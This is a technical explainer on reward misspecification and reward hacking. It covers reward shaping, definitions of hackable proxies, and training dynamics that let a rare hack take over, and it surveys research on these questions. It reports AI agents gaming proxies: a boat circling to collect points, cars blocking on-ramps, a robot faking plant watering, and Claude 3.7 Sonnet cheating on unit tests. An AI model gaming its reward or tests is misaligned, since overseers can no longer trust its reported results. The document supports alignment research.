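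A model can achieve a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time, counting ties as half. The model trained on correctness did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

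On six other datasets, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness and 0.40 for the untrained model. An average gap of 21 points is still large. When the researchers repeated the HotpotQA experiment with other models, calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. This abstention reward produced the same accuracy as RLCR on HotpotQA, 62.1%, but a calibration error of 0.31 when the model had to answer every question and state a confidence. They point out that a model trained with a single abstention reward learns only whether its confidence is above one threshold. Such a reward may also stop the model from attempting hard questions it could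 have learned to answer.

### Later tests found smaller gains and some loss of accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with both rewards and tested them on six sets of problems, including recent competition questions. Each cell shows the result of training on correctness alone, followed by the result of RLCR:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
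| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

Calibration improved every time, but the Llama model lost more than seven points of accuracy. The theorem is about which answers have the highest expected reward, not how quickly a model will learn to give them, so this loss doesn't contradict it. Lee and Lee's own method also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises it when that confidence is high but the answer is wrong. This method recovered much of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.7% with the Llama model, and reduced the calibration error to 0.25.

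One possible reason for the loss is that p² is almost flat near zero. If a model's chance of answering a hard question correctly rises from 5% to 10%, its expected reward rises by 0.05 under the correctness reward but by only 0.0075 under RLCR. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) makes a related objection, that RLCR's lowest reward for a right answer equals its highest reward for a wrong one. Both are 0 and occur when the model states a confidence of 0. The paper warns that this could make learning sensitive to the training data, and proposes a reward that keeps right answers at 1 or above and wrong answers at 0 or below. Setting b to 2 in RLCR would create the same gap. The expected reward would become p + p², so it would rise by 0.0575 when the model's chance rises from 5% to 10%.

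The Brier score may not be the best training signal for confidence. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and trained only its stated uncertainty, so they didn't test RLCR itself. A Brier reward reduced calibration error from 42.0% to 15.7% on questions like those in training, but left it at 33.3% on school mathematics problems, about the same as before training. The errors were lower, at 7.2% and 3.2%, when they trained the model to match an uncertainty estimate based on how much its answers varied across repeated attempts at the same question.

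*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the weight given to different confidence targets. Equal weights, which correspond to the Brier score, gave the best overall calibration, but unequal weights prevented more wrong answers when tolerance for error was low.

Training can also fail to correct a model's confidence if the model never tries a better value. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence values it produces. If it says 95% in every attempt at a question, it never receives the higher reward that 40% would have earned.

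## When does an odd reward in a multi-step task change what the agent should do?

A language model that answers a question usually gets one reward for the whole answer. An agent that steers a boat or sets pandemic rules gets a reward after every step, and its best policy depends on the return, which is the sum of those rewards. A reward that looks wrong at one step may not change the best policy, because later rewards can cancel it out. Absurd behavior can also earn the highest return even when the reward at each step looks sensible.

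### Payments that later steps take back

If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent may rarely receive it and learn very slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are best, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be anything. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

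γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ times its face value. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. The total is the same if the episode never ends, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. This shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

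Consider a corridor with three cells in a row: A, B and the goal. The agent starts at B, and at each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or wait. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A designer then adds shaping with badly chosen potentials of 20 for A, 12 for B and 0 for the goal. The rewards become:

- B to A, away from the goal: 0.9 × 20 − 12 = +6
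- B to the goal: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 12 = −2
- A back to B: 0.9 × 12 − 20 = −9.2
- Waiting at A: 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2

The agent now earns 6 for walking away from the goal and loses 2 for reaching it. A critic who saw only these two steps would conclude that the designer had written the reward backwards. The returns look different:

| Route from B | Return without shaping | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|
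| Straight to the goal | 10 | −2 |
| To A, back to B, then to the goal | 8.1 | −3.9 |
| To A, then wait there forever | 0 | −12 |

Each return has fallen by 12, the potential of B, so going straight to the goal is still best by the same margin.

The cancellation depends on details that don't show up in any single step. If the designer forgets γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the agent can collect 8 for moving to A and then wait there without penalty, while going to the goal still gives −2. A short time limit can also make waiting at A better than going to the goal. If every episode stops after six steps, an agent that goes to A and waits finishes with about −1.4, because the penalties for waiting haven't yet reduced the 6 it received for moving there to below −2. With a limit of seven steps it finishes with −2.4, and the goal is best again.

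*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

### Sensible payments that add up to going in circles

Suppose the designer of the corridor instead gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B then gets 1 on every second step, so without discounting its return grows without limit, even though no single reward looks like a mistake.

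With discounting, the best behaviour depends on how much the agent values later rewards. Going straight to the goal earns 11, the original 10 plus 1 for the step. Moving back and forth forever earns γ/(1 − γ²), which is 4.7 if γ is 0.9 and 49.7 if γ is 0.99. When γ is above about 0.956, moving back and forth earns more than finishing, so the same rewards that are harmless at a lower γ can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal.

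Deducting 1 for each step away from the goal removes the fault. Without discounting, this is potential-based shaping with each state's potential equal to minus its distance from the goal, so the rewards around any loop add up to zero. The case to look for is therefore a loop with a positive total, since a single reward can't reveal this kind of fault.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that aren't differences in potential, and give methods for building potentials from distances or subgoals.

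The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress round the course. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) uses the game as an example of reward shaping that changes the best policy because it isn't potential-based.

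Here the refuting case compares two whole policies, circling and finishing. The agent scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so the score ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The case is also evidence of harm, at least within the game, because an ordinary training run found the bad policy. The same score had caused little trouble with human players, most of whom try to finish the race anyway.

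### Nearly every proxy misranks some pair of policies

The boat race fits the definition of a hackable pair of reward functions that Skalse and colleagues proposed. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the proxy and the intended reward, the pair is hackable when some policies π and π′ satisfy

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their earlier cleaning robot example shows that this condition is easy to meet. The intended reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen was (1, 1, 1), and the hackable proxy, which counted only the attic, was (1, 0, 0).

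The proxy (1, 1, 0) leaves out only the kitchen, and it is safe if the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms. A list scores higher than another under this proxy only if it includes at least one more of the other two rooms, the attic and bedroom. The lower-scoring list can make up for that by including the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth only 1 to the owner, so that list can at most equal the higher-scoring one in value. The proxy gives the same score whether or not the robot cleans the kitchen, which is a tie the owner would not accept.

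Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on how large they are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of (1, 1, 1) never reverses the order of two lists of rooms to clean. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, and the owner gets 2.5 instead of 3. Roughly, for the proxy to be safe, the details it omits must matter less in total than any detail it keeps.

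Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

- The first always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen. It scores 2 under both rewards.
- The second always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99% of the time. It scores 1.99 under the proxy (1, 1, 0) and 2.99 under the intended reward.

The proxy prefers the first policy by 0.01 and the owner prefers the second by 0.99.

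Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent can choose any stochastic policy, meaning one that gives probabilities to actions. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that this is true of any two reward functions unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

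The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times, after discounting, that a policy takes action a in state s. Then

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The return under each reward function R therefore rises fastest in one direction in the space of visit counts. Small changes to a stochastic policy can shift its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. If two reward functions have different directions within that space, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other. For the robot, one such shift is cleaning the bedroom slightly more and the kitchen much less.

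Ignoring policies that no good learning algorithm would produce doesn't avoid the theorem, which still holds when one considers only policies with near-optimal return, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had overlooked, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the intended reward or reverse it.

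If a critic finds two policies that a proxy ranks in the wrong order, they have therefore refuted the claim that it ranks every pair correctly. This is weak evidence of practical harm, because almost every proxy misranks some pair, including proxies that work well. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank a policy that did so too low. They also cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built faulty proxies by hand in nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

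The size of a reversal is more informative than its existence. If the proxy and the intended reward never differ by more than c at any step, a policy's returns under the two rewards differ by at most c/(1 − γ). So when the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the policies' returns differ by at most c/(1 − γ) under at least one of the rewards. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.1. The true disagreement may be much smaller than the limit. In the corridor, shaping changed some rewards by as much as 12 without reversing any pair.

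*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar limit for agents that have the right reward but plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ (in total variation distance). If the model and the real environment rank two policies in opposite orders, the difference in value between the policies can't exceed δ/(1 − γ)² in both. For δ = 0.001, that limit is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 but 10 when γ is 0.99, so small errors can matter much more when an agent plans far ahead. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to pose meaningful safety problems.

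### Comparing the best policy under the proxy with ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition that fewer reward functions would meet. They start from how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer may choose average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Their definition therefore relies on a reference policy, such as typical human driving.

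The proxy and the intended reward must be positively correlated (r > 0) over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. This excludes reward functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the intended reward with its sign reversed. The reference policy's result is also the threshold for hacking, so a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it is at least as good.

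Suppose a robot's reference policy is to spend half its time cleaning, which earns 1 under both the proxy and the intended reward, and half its time resting, which earns 0 under both. The robot could also flood the room. The proxy measures dirt removed and gives 5 for flooding, while the intended reward is −10 because the water ruins the floor. The reference policy never floods the room, so the correlation between the two rewards under that policy is 1. But the best policy under the proxy is to flood the room at every step, so the proxy is hackable.

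Whether the reward qualifies as a proxy depends on the reference policy. If the robot normally flooded the room 1% of the time and split the rest equally between cleaning and resting, the correlation would be about −0.28. The reward would then no longer qualify, although the incentive to flood the room would be the same.

The correlation also compares rewards one step at a time, so harmless shaping can lower it. In the corridor example, suppose the reference policy moves from B to A or to the goal with equal probability, and always returns from A to B. The shaped reward then has a correlation of about −0.16 with the original, counting the time after the agent reaches the goal. It therefore fails the test for a reasonable proxy, even though it ranks every policy correctly.

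### What happened when the researchers optimised correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated tasks:

- **Traffic.** The proxy is average speed and the intended reward is shorter total commuting time. Self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while other cars waited indefinitely to join it.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.
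- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of the insulin ahead of the patients' health.
- **Chatbot.** A small reward model serves as the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the intended reward.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot has to water plants, but if it stands in a sprinkler, all the plants appear to be watered.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the intended reward under the reference policy, and optimising it made the intended reward fall below the reference policy's. The researchers also tried subtracting a penalty for departing from the reference policy. These are the median intended returns over five training runs, where higher is better:

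| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the penalty, the same faulty rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy every time. However, the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best intended return, and a designer who can't measure the intended reward couldn't choose it as well. The tasks were also known examples of reward hacking, so they show that the definition covers cases people already recognise, but not how often a correlated proxy is hackable.

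The penalty is based on the χ² divergence, which measures how far the share of time that a policy spends on each state and action departs from the reference policy's. It is zero if the shares are identical, and infinite if the new policy does something that the reference policy never does. For policies that avoid such novelties, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the improvement in the intended reward is at least

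(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where G is the improvement in the proxy reward. Both improvements are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. A weaker correlation therefore calls for a stronger penalty.

The researchers compared this with penalising changes in the probabilities of actions, as developers commonly do when training chatbots. The second method failed to improve on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range.

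### How later work uses and disputes the definition

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, accept the definition but consider the guarantee weak. Many different intended rewards have the same correlation with a given proxy, so they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The improvement in that worst case is

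r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

Suppose that half the reference policy's steps earn a proxy reward of 1 and half earn 0, and that r is 0.5. A new policy takes only the steps that earn 1, in the same proportions as before. G and χ² are then both 1. Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees an improvement of 0.27 standard deviations in the intended reward. The new formula guarantees 0.5, which is exactly how much the intended reward improves.

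On all five tasks tested, the new method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It was designed to raise worst-case returns, but its average returns were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. Neither guarantee covers behaviour that never occurs under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation places no limit on how low the intended reward could be for such behaviour. The whole problem in the flooding example comes from behaviour of this kind.

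Another approach is to find and correct the faulty rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that correcting the rewards for a few transitions can be enough to restore good performance. Its method trains a policy on the current reward, has people compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, lowers the rewards that seem too high, and repeats. In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, with simulated human judgements, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. In the glucose task, though, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made performance worse.

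The paper also proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that people's comparisons contain no mistakes. The repaired reward is then unhackable under both definitions, but for Skalse and colleagues' definition the result covers only the trained and reference policies. Their theorem would still apply over all stochastic policies.

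The glucose task illustrates Marklund and colleagues' earlier objection to using a reference policy as the threshold. A policy slightly worse than the reference would count as reward hacking even if it left patients far healthier than they would have been without insulin. The definition also treats a policy that falls just short of the reference the same as one that falls as far short as the −599 in the table.

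## Why do some wrong rewards have no effect on training?

Nearly every proxy misranks some pair of policies, but a training run passes through very few of the possible policies. A wrong reward affects the run only if it changes the steps training takes. Those steps depend on both the score and how often the model produces the wrongly scored output.

### One step of training

Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which repeat four operations:

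- The model writes several responses to a prompt.
- The reward function scores each response.
- The training program subtracts the average score from each score. The difference is the response's advantage.
- The program adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

In the simplest case, the model picks from a fixed list of outputs and has one adjustable number, a log-weight, for each. An output's probability π(y) is e raised to the power of its log-weight, divided by the total of these values for all outputs. Let r(y) be the reward for output y, and let J be the average reward, Σ π(y) × r(y). If the log-weight of y rises by a small amount d, its probability rises by π(y)(1 − π(y))d, and every other output z loses π(y)π(z)d. Together these changes raise the average reward by

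π(y) × (r(y) − J) × d

Policy-gradient training changes each log-weight in proportion to how much it affects the average reward. The log-weight of an output y therefore grows at a rate equal to y's probability times its advantage.

Suppose a common output has a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.1, while a rare, overrated one has a probability of 0.0001 and an advantage of 0.5. Their growth rates, probability times advantage, are 0.02 and 0.00005, so training reinforces the common output 400 times as fast. If both are wrong answers, the common one affects training far more, even though the rare one looks worse on a list of scores.

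These rates are averages, because a real program learns only from the responses it samples. An output with a probability of 0.0001 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 responses. In the sampled version analysed in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), an output's log-weight doesn't change at a step where the output isn't sampled.

### Errors that make no difference

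Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify reward errors as harmful, harmless or helpful according to their effect on training. Their theory assumes a single prompt, a finite list of outputs, exact averages instead of samples, very small steps, and log-weights that are linear functions of the model's parameters.

A reward that is too high but still below average can be harmless. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 and a wrong answer that deserves 0 gets 0.3. Its advantage, the reward minus the average, is −0.2, so training makes the answer less likely. Under the theory's assumptions, the average never falls, so an output that starts below it stays below it. A mistaken below-average reward can still do harm in two cases. If it goes to the best output, training discourages the answer the designer wants. If it goes to an output that closely resembles highly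 rated ones, that output can become more likely along with them.

Errors on very improbable outputs are also harmless, at least for a while. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a certain set of outputs, and by at most Δ. Shang and colleagues prove that training on either reward gives nearly the same policy up to time T if the set's starting probability is at most

2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

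Here ε is the largest allowed difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of outputs. B depends on how the model represents outputs, and is 1 when each output has its own log-weight. The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time T. With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the set's starting probability can be at most about 1 in 7,400 if T is 0.5, 1 in 1.1 million if T is 1, and 1 in 24 billion if T is 2.

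The bound is very cautious, but no such guarantee can last forever. Geodesic considers a model that can attempt tasks honestly, which earns 0.8 on average because it can solve only 80% of them, or use a hack that always earns 1. If these are the only two options and the hack has probability p, the growth-rate formula implies that p rises at a rate of 0.4p²(1 − p)². The time until the model uses the hack half the time is then:

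| Starting probability of the hack | Training time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33 |
| 1% | 270 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 |

A hack that is ten times rarer still reaches one half, but takes about ten times as long. For the rarest hack in the table, the bound with ε = 0.5 covers less than one unit of time, while the hack takes 25,000 units to reach one half.

In Geodesic's simulations, the model can solve a task honestly, use a hack or fail. When the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to solve tasks honestly, and further training moves it towards the hack. With small samples, luck also affects the result, because a hack that appears in the first few steps can take over early.

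### Errors that help, and errors that cause delay

Underrating a mediocre output can speed up training. Shang and colleagues simulated a model with five possible outputs, using the correct reward and then a reward that wrongly treats the mediocre output as bad. In one of their settings, the initial growth rates work out as follows:

| Output | Starting probability | Correct reward | Growth rate | Wrong reward | Growth rate |
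|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each of three bad ones | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the correct reward, the mediocre output's log-weight grows eight times as fast as the best one's, and the best output's probability falls at first. Once the model gives the mediocre output nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output is so rare that its log-weight barely grows, so training stalls. With the wrong reward, only the best output has a positive advantage, so the model moves straight towards it.

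They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best output starts with a small probability p, training on the correct reward takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13), while training on the wrong one takes at most on the order of 1/p, so the gap grows without limit as p shrinks.

The wrong reward in this example is badly hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. It ranks a policy that gives the best output 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise (true average reward −0.8) above a policy that always gives the mediocre output (true average reward 0.8). This pair proves that the reward misranks policies, but the model still learns the best output sooner with it.

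Underrating a mediocre output tends to save more training time when the best output is much rarer than the mediocre one at the start. The effect also depends on how the model represents the two outputs. If their representations are very similar, learning the mediocre output can be a step towards the best one, and underrating it may prevent the model from reaching the best one. If their representations point in opposite directions, training with the correct reward stalls for even longer, perhaps permanently.

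The same mechanism can make an error harmful even when training doesn't end in reward hacking. Suppose the reward function gives a common bad output 0.8 instead of −1, but still gives the best output 1. The optimal policy is still the right one, so comparing optimal policies wouldn't reveal the error. Yet the model may produce the bad output for most of training. The more familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, in which case further training makes the model worse.

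### When partial credit gets in the way

Designers face this problem when a task has several requirements. Suppose a response must meet two constraints, and a model meets both 1% of the time, only the easier one 50% of the time, and neither otherwise. If each constraint earns half a point, the average reward is 0.26. If we treat each of the three kinds of response as a single output, the growth rate is 0.12 for meeting only the easier constraint and 0.0074 for meeting both. If only fully correct responses earn a point, the growth rate for meeting both rises to 0.0099, and the rate for meeting only the easier constraint becomes negative.

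Shang and colleagues tested this by adding pairs of instructions to prompts, such as starting the response with a verb or putting every word on a new line. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with partial credit and with an all-or-nothing reward. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, it might learn only that one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

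In the difficult case, however, the all-or-nothing reward taught the model both constraints in only about half of the runs, and in the others the model learned neither. If no sampled response is fully correct, every response gets 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that step. For some other pairs of constraints, partial credit taught the model both even though one was much easier at the start, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. The paper also cites earlier work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using it throughout.

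### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better response a higher score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model gives three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the answers perfectly, but under the second, no answer scores more than 0.01 above the average, so training barely changes the model.

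Rescaling the second set of scores would fix this example, and developers often do rescale rewards. But rescaling may not help if most of the reward model's range separates responses that the language model rarely gives. Training speed depends on the variance of the reward over the responses the language model produces. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as this variance to the power of −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long.

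To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models, using a stronger reward model as the true reward. Five of the six had learned from comparisons and ranked pairs of the language model's own responses correctly 59–66% of the time. The researchers made the sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order, so it was 100% accurate. The variance of its rewards was 0.11, compared with 0.31–0.63 for the others after rescaling, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned models worked better than the true reward.

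After one training pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the language model's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of its variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell because of reward hacking. When people use a reward model to pick the best of several finished responses, only accuracy matters, because the choice depends only on the ranking.

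### Counting only the errors that matter

If some errors are harmless, a measure that ignores them should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues designed a "harm-aware" accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the language model's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using a separate reward model as the true reward. The table, derived from the paper's published results, gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward. It also gives the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

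| Language model | Correlation, standard → harm-aware | Gain lost, standard → harm-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 → 0.3 | 26% → 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 → 0.4 | 18% → 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 → −0.2 | 16% → 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 → 0.3 | 3% → 3% |

The new measure helped with both Llama models but not with the other two. For Qwen the two measures were almost identical, because hardly any wrongly ranked responses scored below this untuned model's low average. With 13 reward models per row, chance could also explain differences of this size. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help, although the theory implies that errors on them matter less. Both measures did worse when the researchers calculated them on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, instead of on the training prompts.

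A reward model's accuracy is not enough to predict how training with it will turn out. The reward model internlm2-1.8b ranked 83% of the comparisons correctly. It gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 reward models, but made Llama-3.2-1B so much worse that a GPT judge preferred the trained version to the original less than 1% of the time.

### Does a trained model seek reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward in policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the agent won't necessarily come to want reward. On this view, critics are mistaken when, as they sometimes do, they work out which behaviour would maximise a reward function and expect a capable agent to behave that way.

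Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses reinforce recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason to expect that it will, because training has never reinforced thoughts about the button. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one.

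Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who care about many other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner thinks their conditions are unrealistic, because an agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

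Turner reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagreed, and had described reward maximisation as the default behaviour of trained policies, even outside the situations they trained on. A reader of this account suggested that the two were discussing different things. The training process does search for a policy with high reward, but the resulting policy can still have other aims. Turner thinks Bengio meant the policies themselves.

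Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agrees that reward-seeking isn't true by definition but considers it a real possibility. He counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests as an example. Whether it qualifies depends on the definition, because a model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to score well but may have done so without any reasoning about reward. Turner treats exploiting such shortcuts as separate from reward-seeking.

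Suppose a model sometimes solves a task to help the user and sometimes to score well, and succeeds equally often either way. In the growth-rate formula, both motives then have the same advantage, and Geodesic shows that whichever is more common at the start becomes steadily more dominant. The reward can't distinguish them, although they may lead to different behaviour in new situations. As Turner argues, a motive that never occurs can't be reinforced. But language models have read about reward before this training begins, and for that reason he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he once did.

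*Physics of RL* (2026) describes how reward-seeking could become dominant even if it starts out rare. In its model, an agent can learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it can work out what the grader rewards and do that. If the second approach works better on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well, practice on each task strengthens it for all the others. Training on enough different tasks then makes it dominant, and the rarer it is at the start, the more kinds of task this takes. These results come from equations, and the essay proposes experiments to test whether language models follow them. It cites an earlier paper that found reasoning about reward in a model nobody had trained to reason that way. In a comment, Steve Byrnes objected that the essay conflates whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change.

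### Outputs that the model never produces

A critic may construct an absurd response, show that the reward function scores it highly, and find that the model never writes anything like it. The case still refutes the claim that the function scores every response correctly. But it is weak evidence that training will go wrong, because training doesn't directly reinforce a response that the model never writes.

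However, a response that never appears in a set of samples may still be possible. If it is absent from 100,000 samples, its probability is probably below about 0.003%. A short training run may never sample a response that rare, but a long one eventually can, as with the hack that started at 0.01%.

A response can also become more likely without appearing in training, because a language model has no separate log-weight for each response. In Shang and colleagues' model, an output's log-weight also changes with the growth rates of all the other outputs, each multiplied by how similar the two outputs are. If the earlier pair, with growth rates of 0.02 and 0.00005, has a similarity of 0.5, the common output adds 0.01 to the rare one's growth rate, 200 times what the rare one contributes itself. If a reward function overrates flattery, the extreme example a critic points to may be too rare to matter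 at first, but milder flattery that the model already writes could make it more common.

An error that is harmless for one model may matter for another. Razin and colleagues prove that training with the same reward model can improve one language model quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, because the two produce different responses. So a developer who reuses a reward function with a new model can't rely on the old model's samples to show that the new one won't produce a wrongly scored response.

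A critic can make a much stronger case by sampling responses from the model that developers plan to train. If some responses already have the same fault and score above the model's average, training will tend to reinforce them from the first step. Whether the model learns to exploit the scoring errors also depends on how regular those errors are, which researchers have tested by deliberately adding errors to automatic checkers.

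## Which wrong verdicts does training learn to exploit?

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong answer that passes, and a false negative is a right answer that fails. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. If a model is right with probability c, its response passes with probability

0.2 × (1 − c) + 0.9 × c = 0.2 + 0.7c

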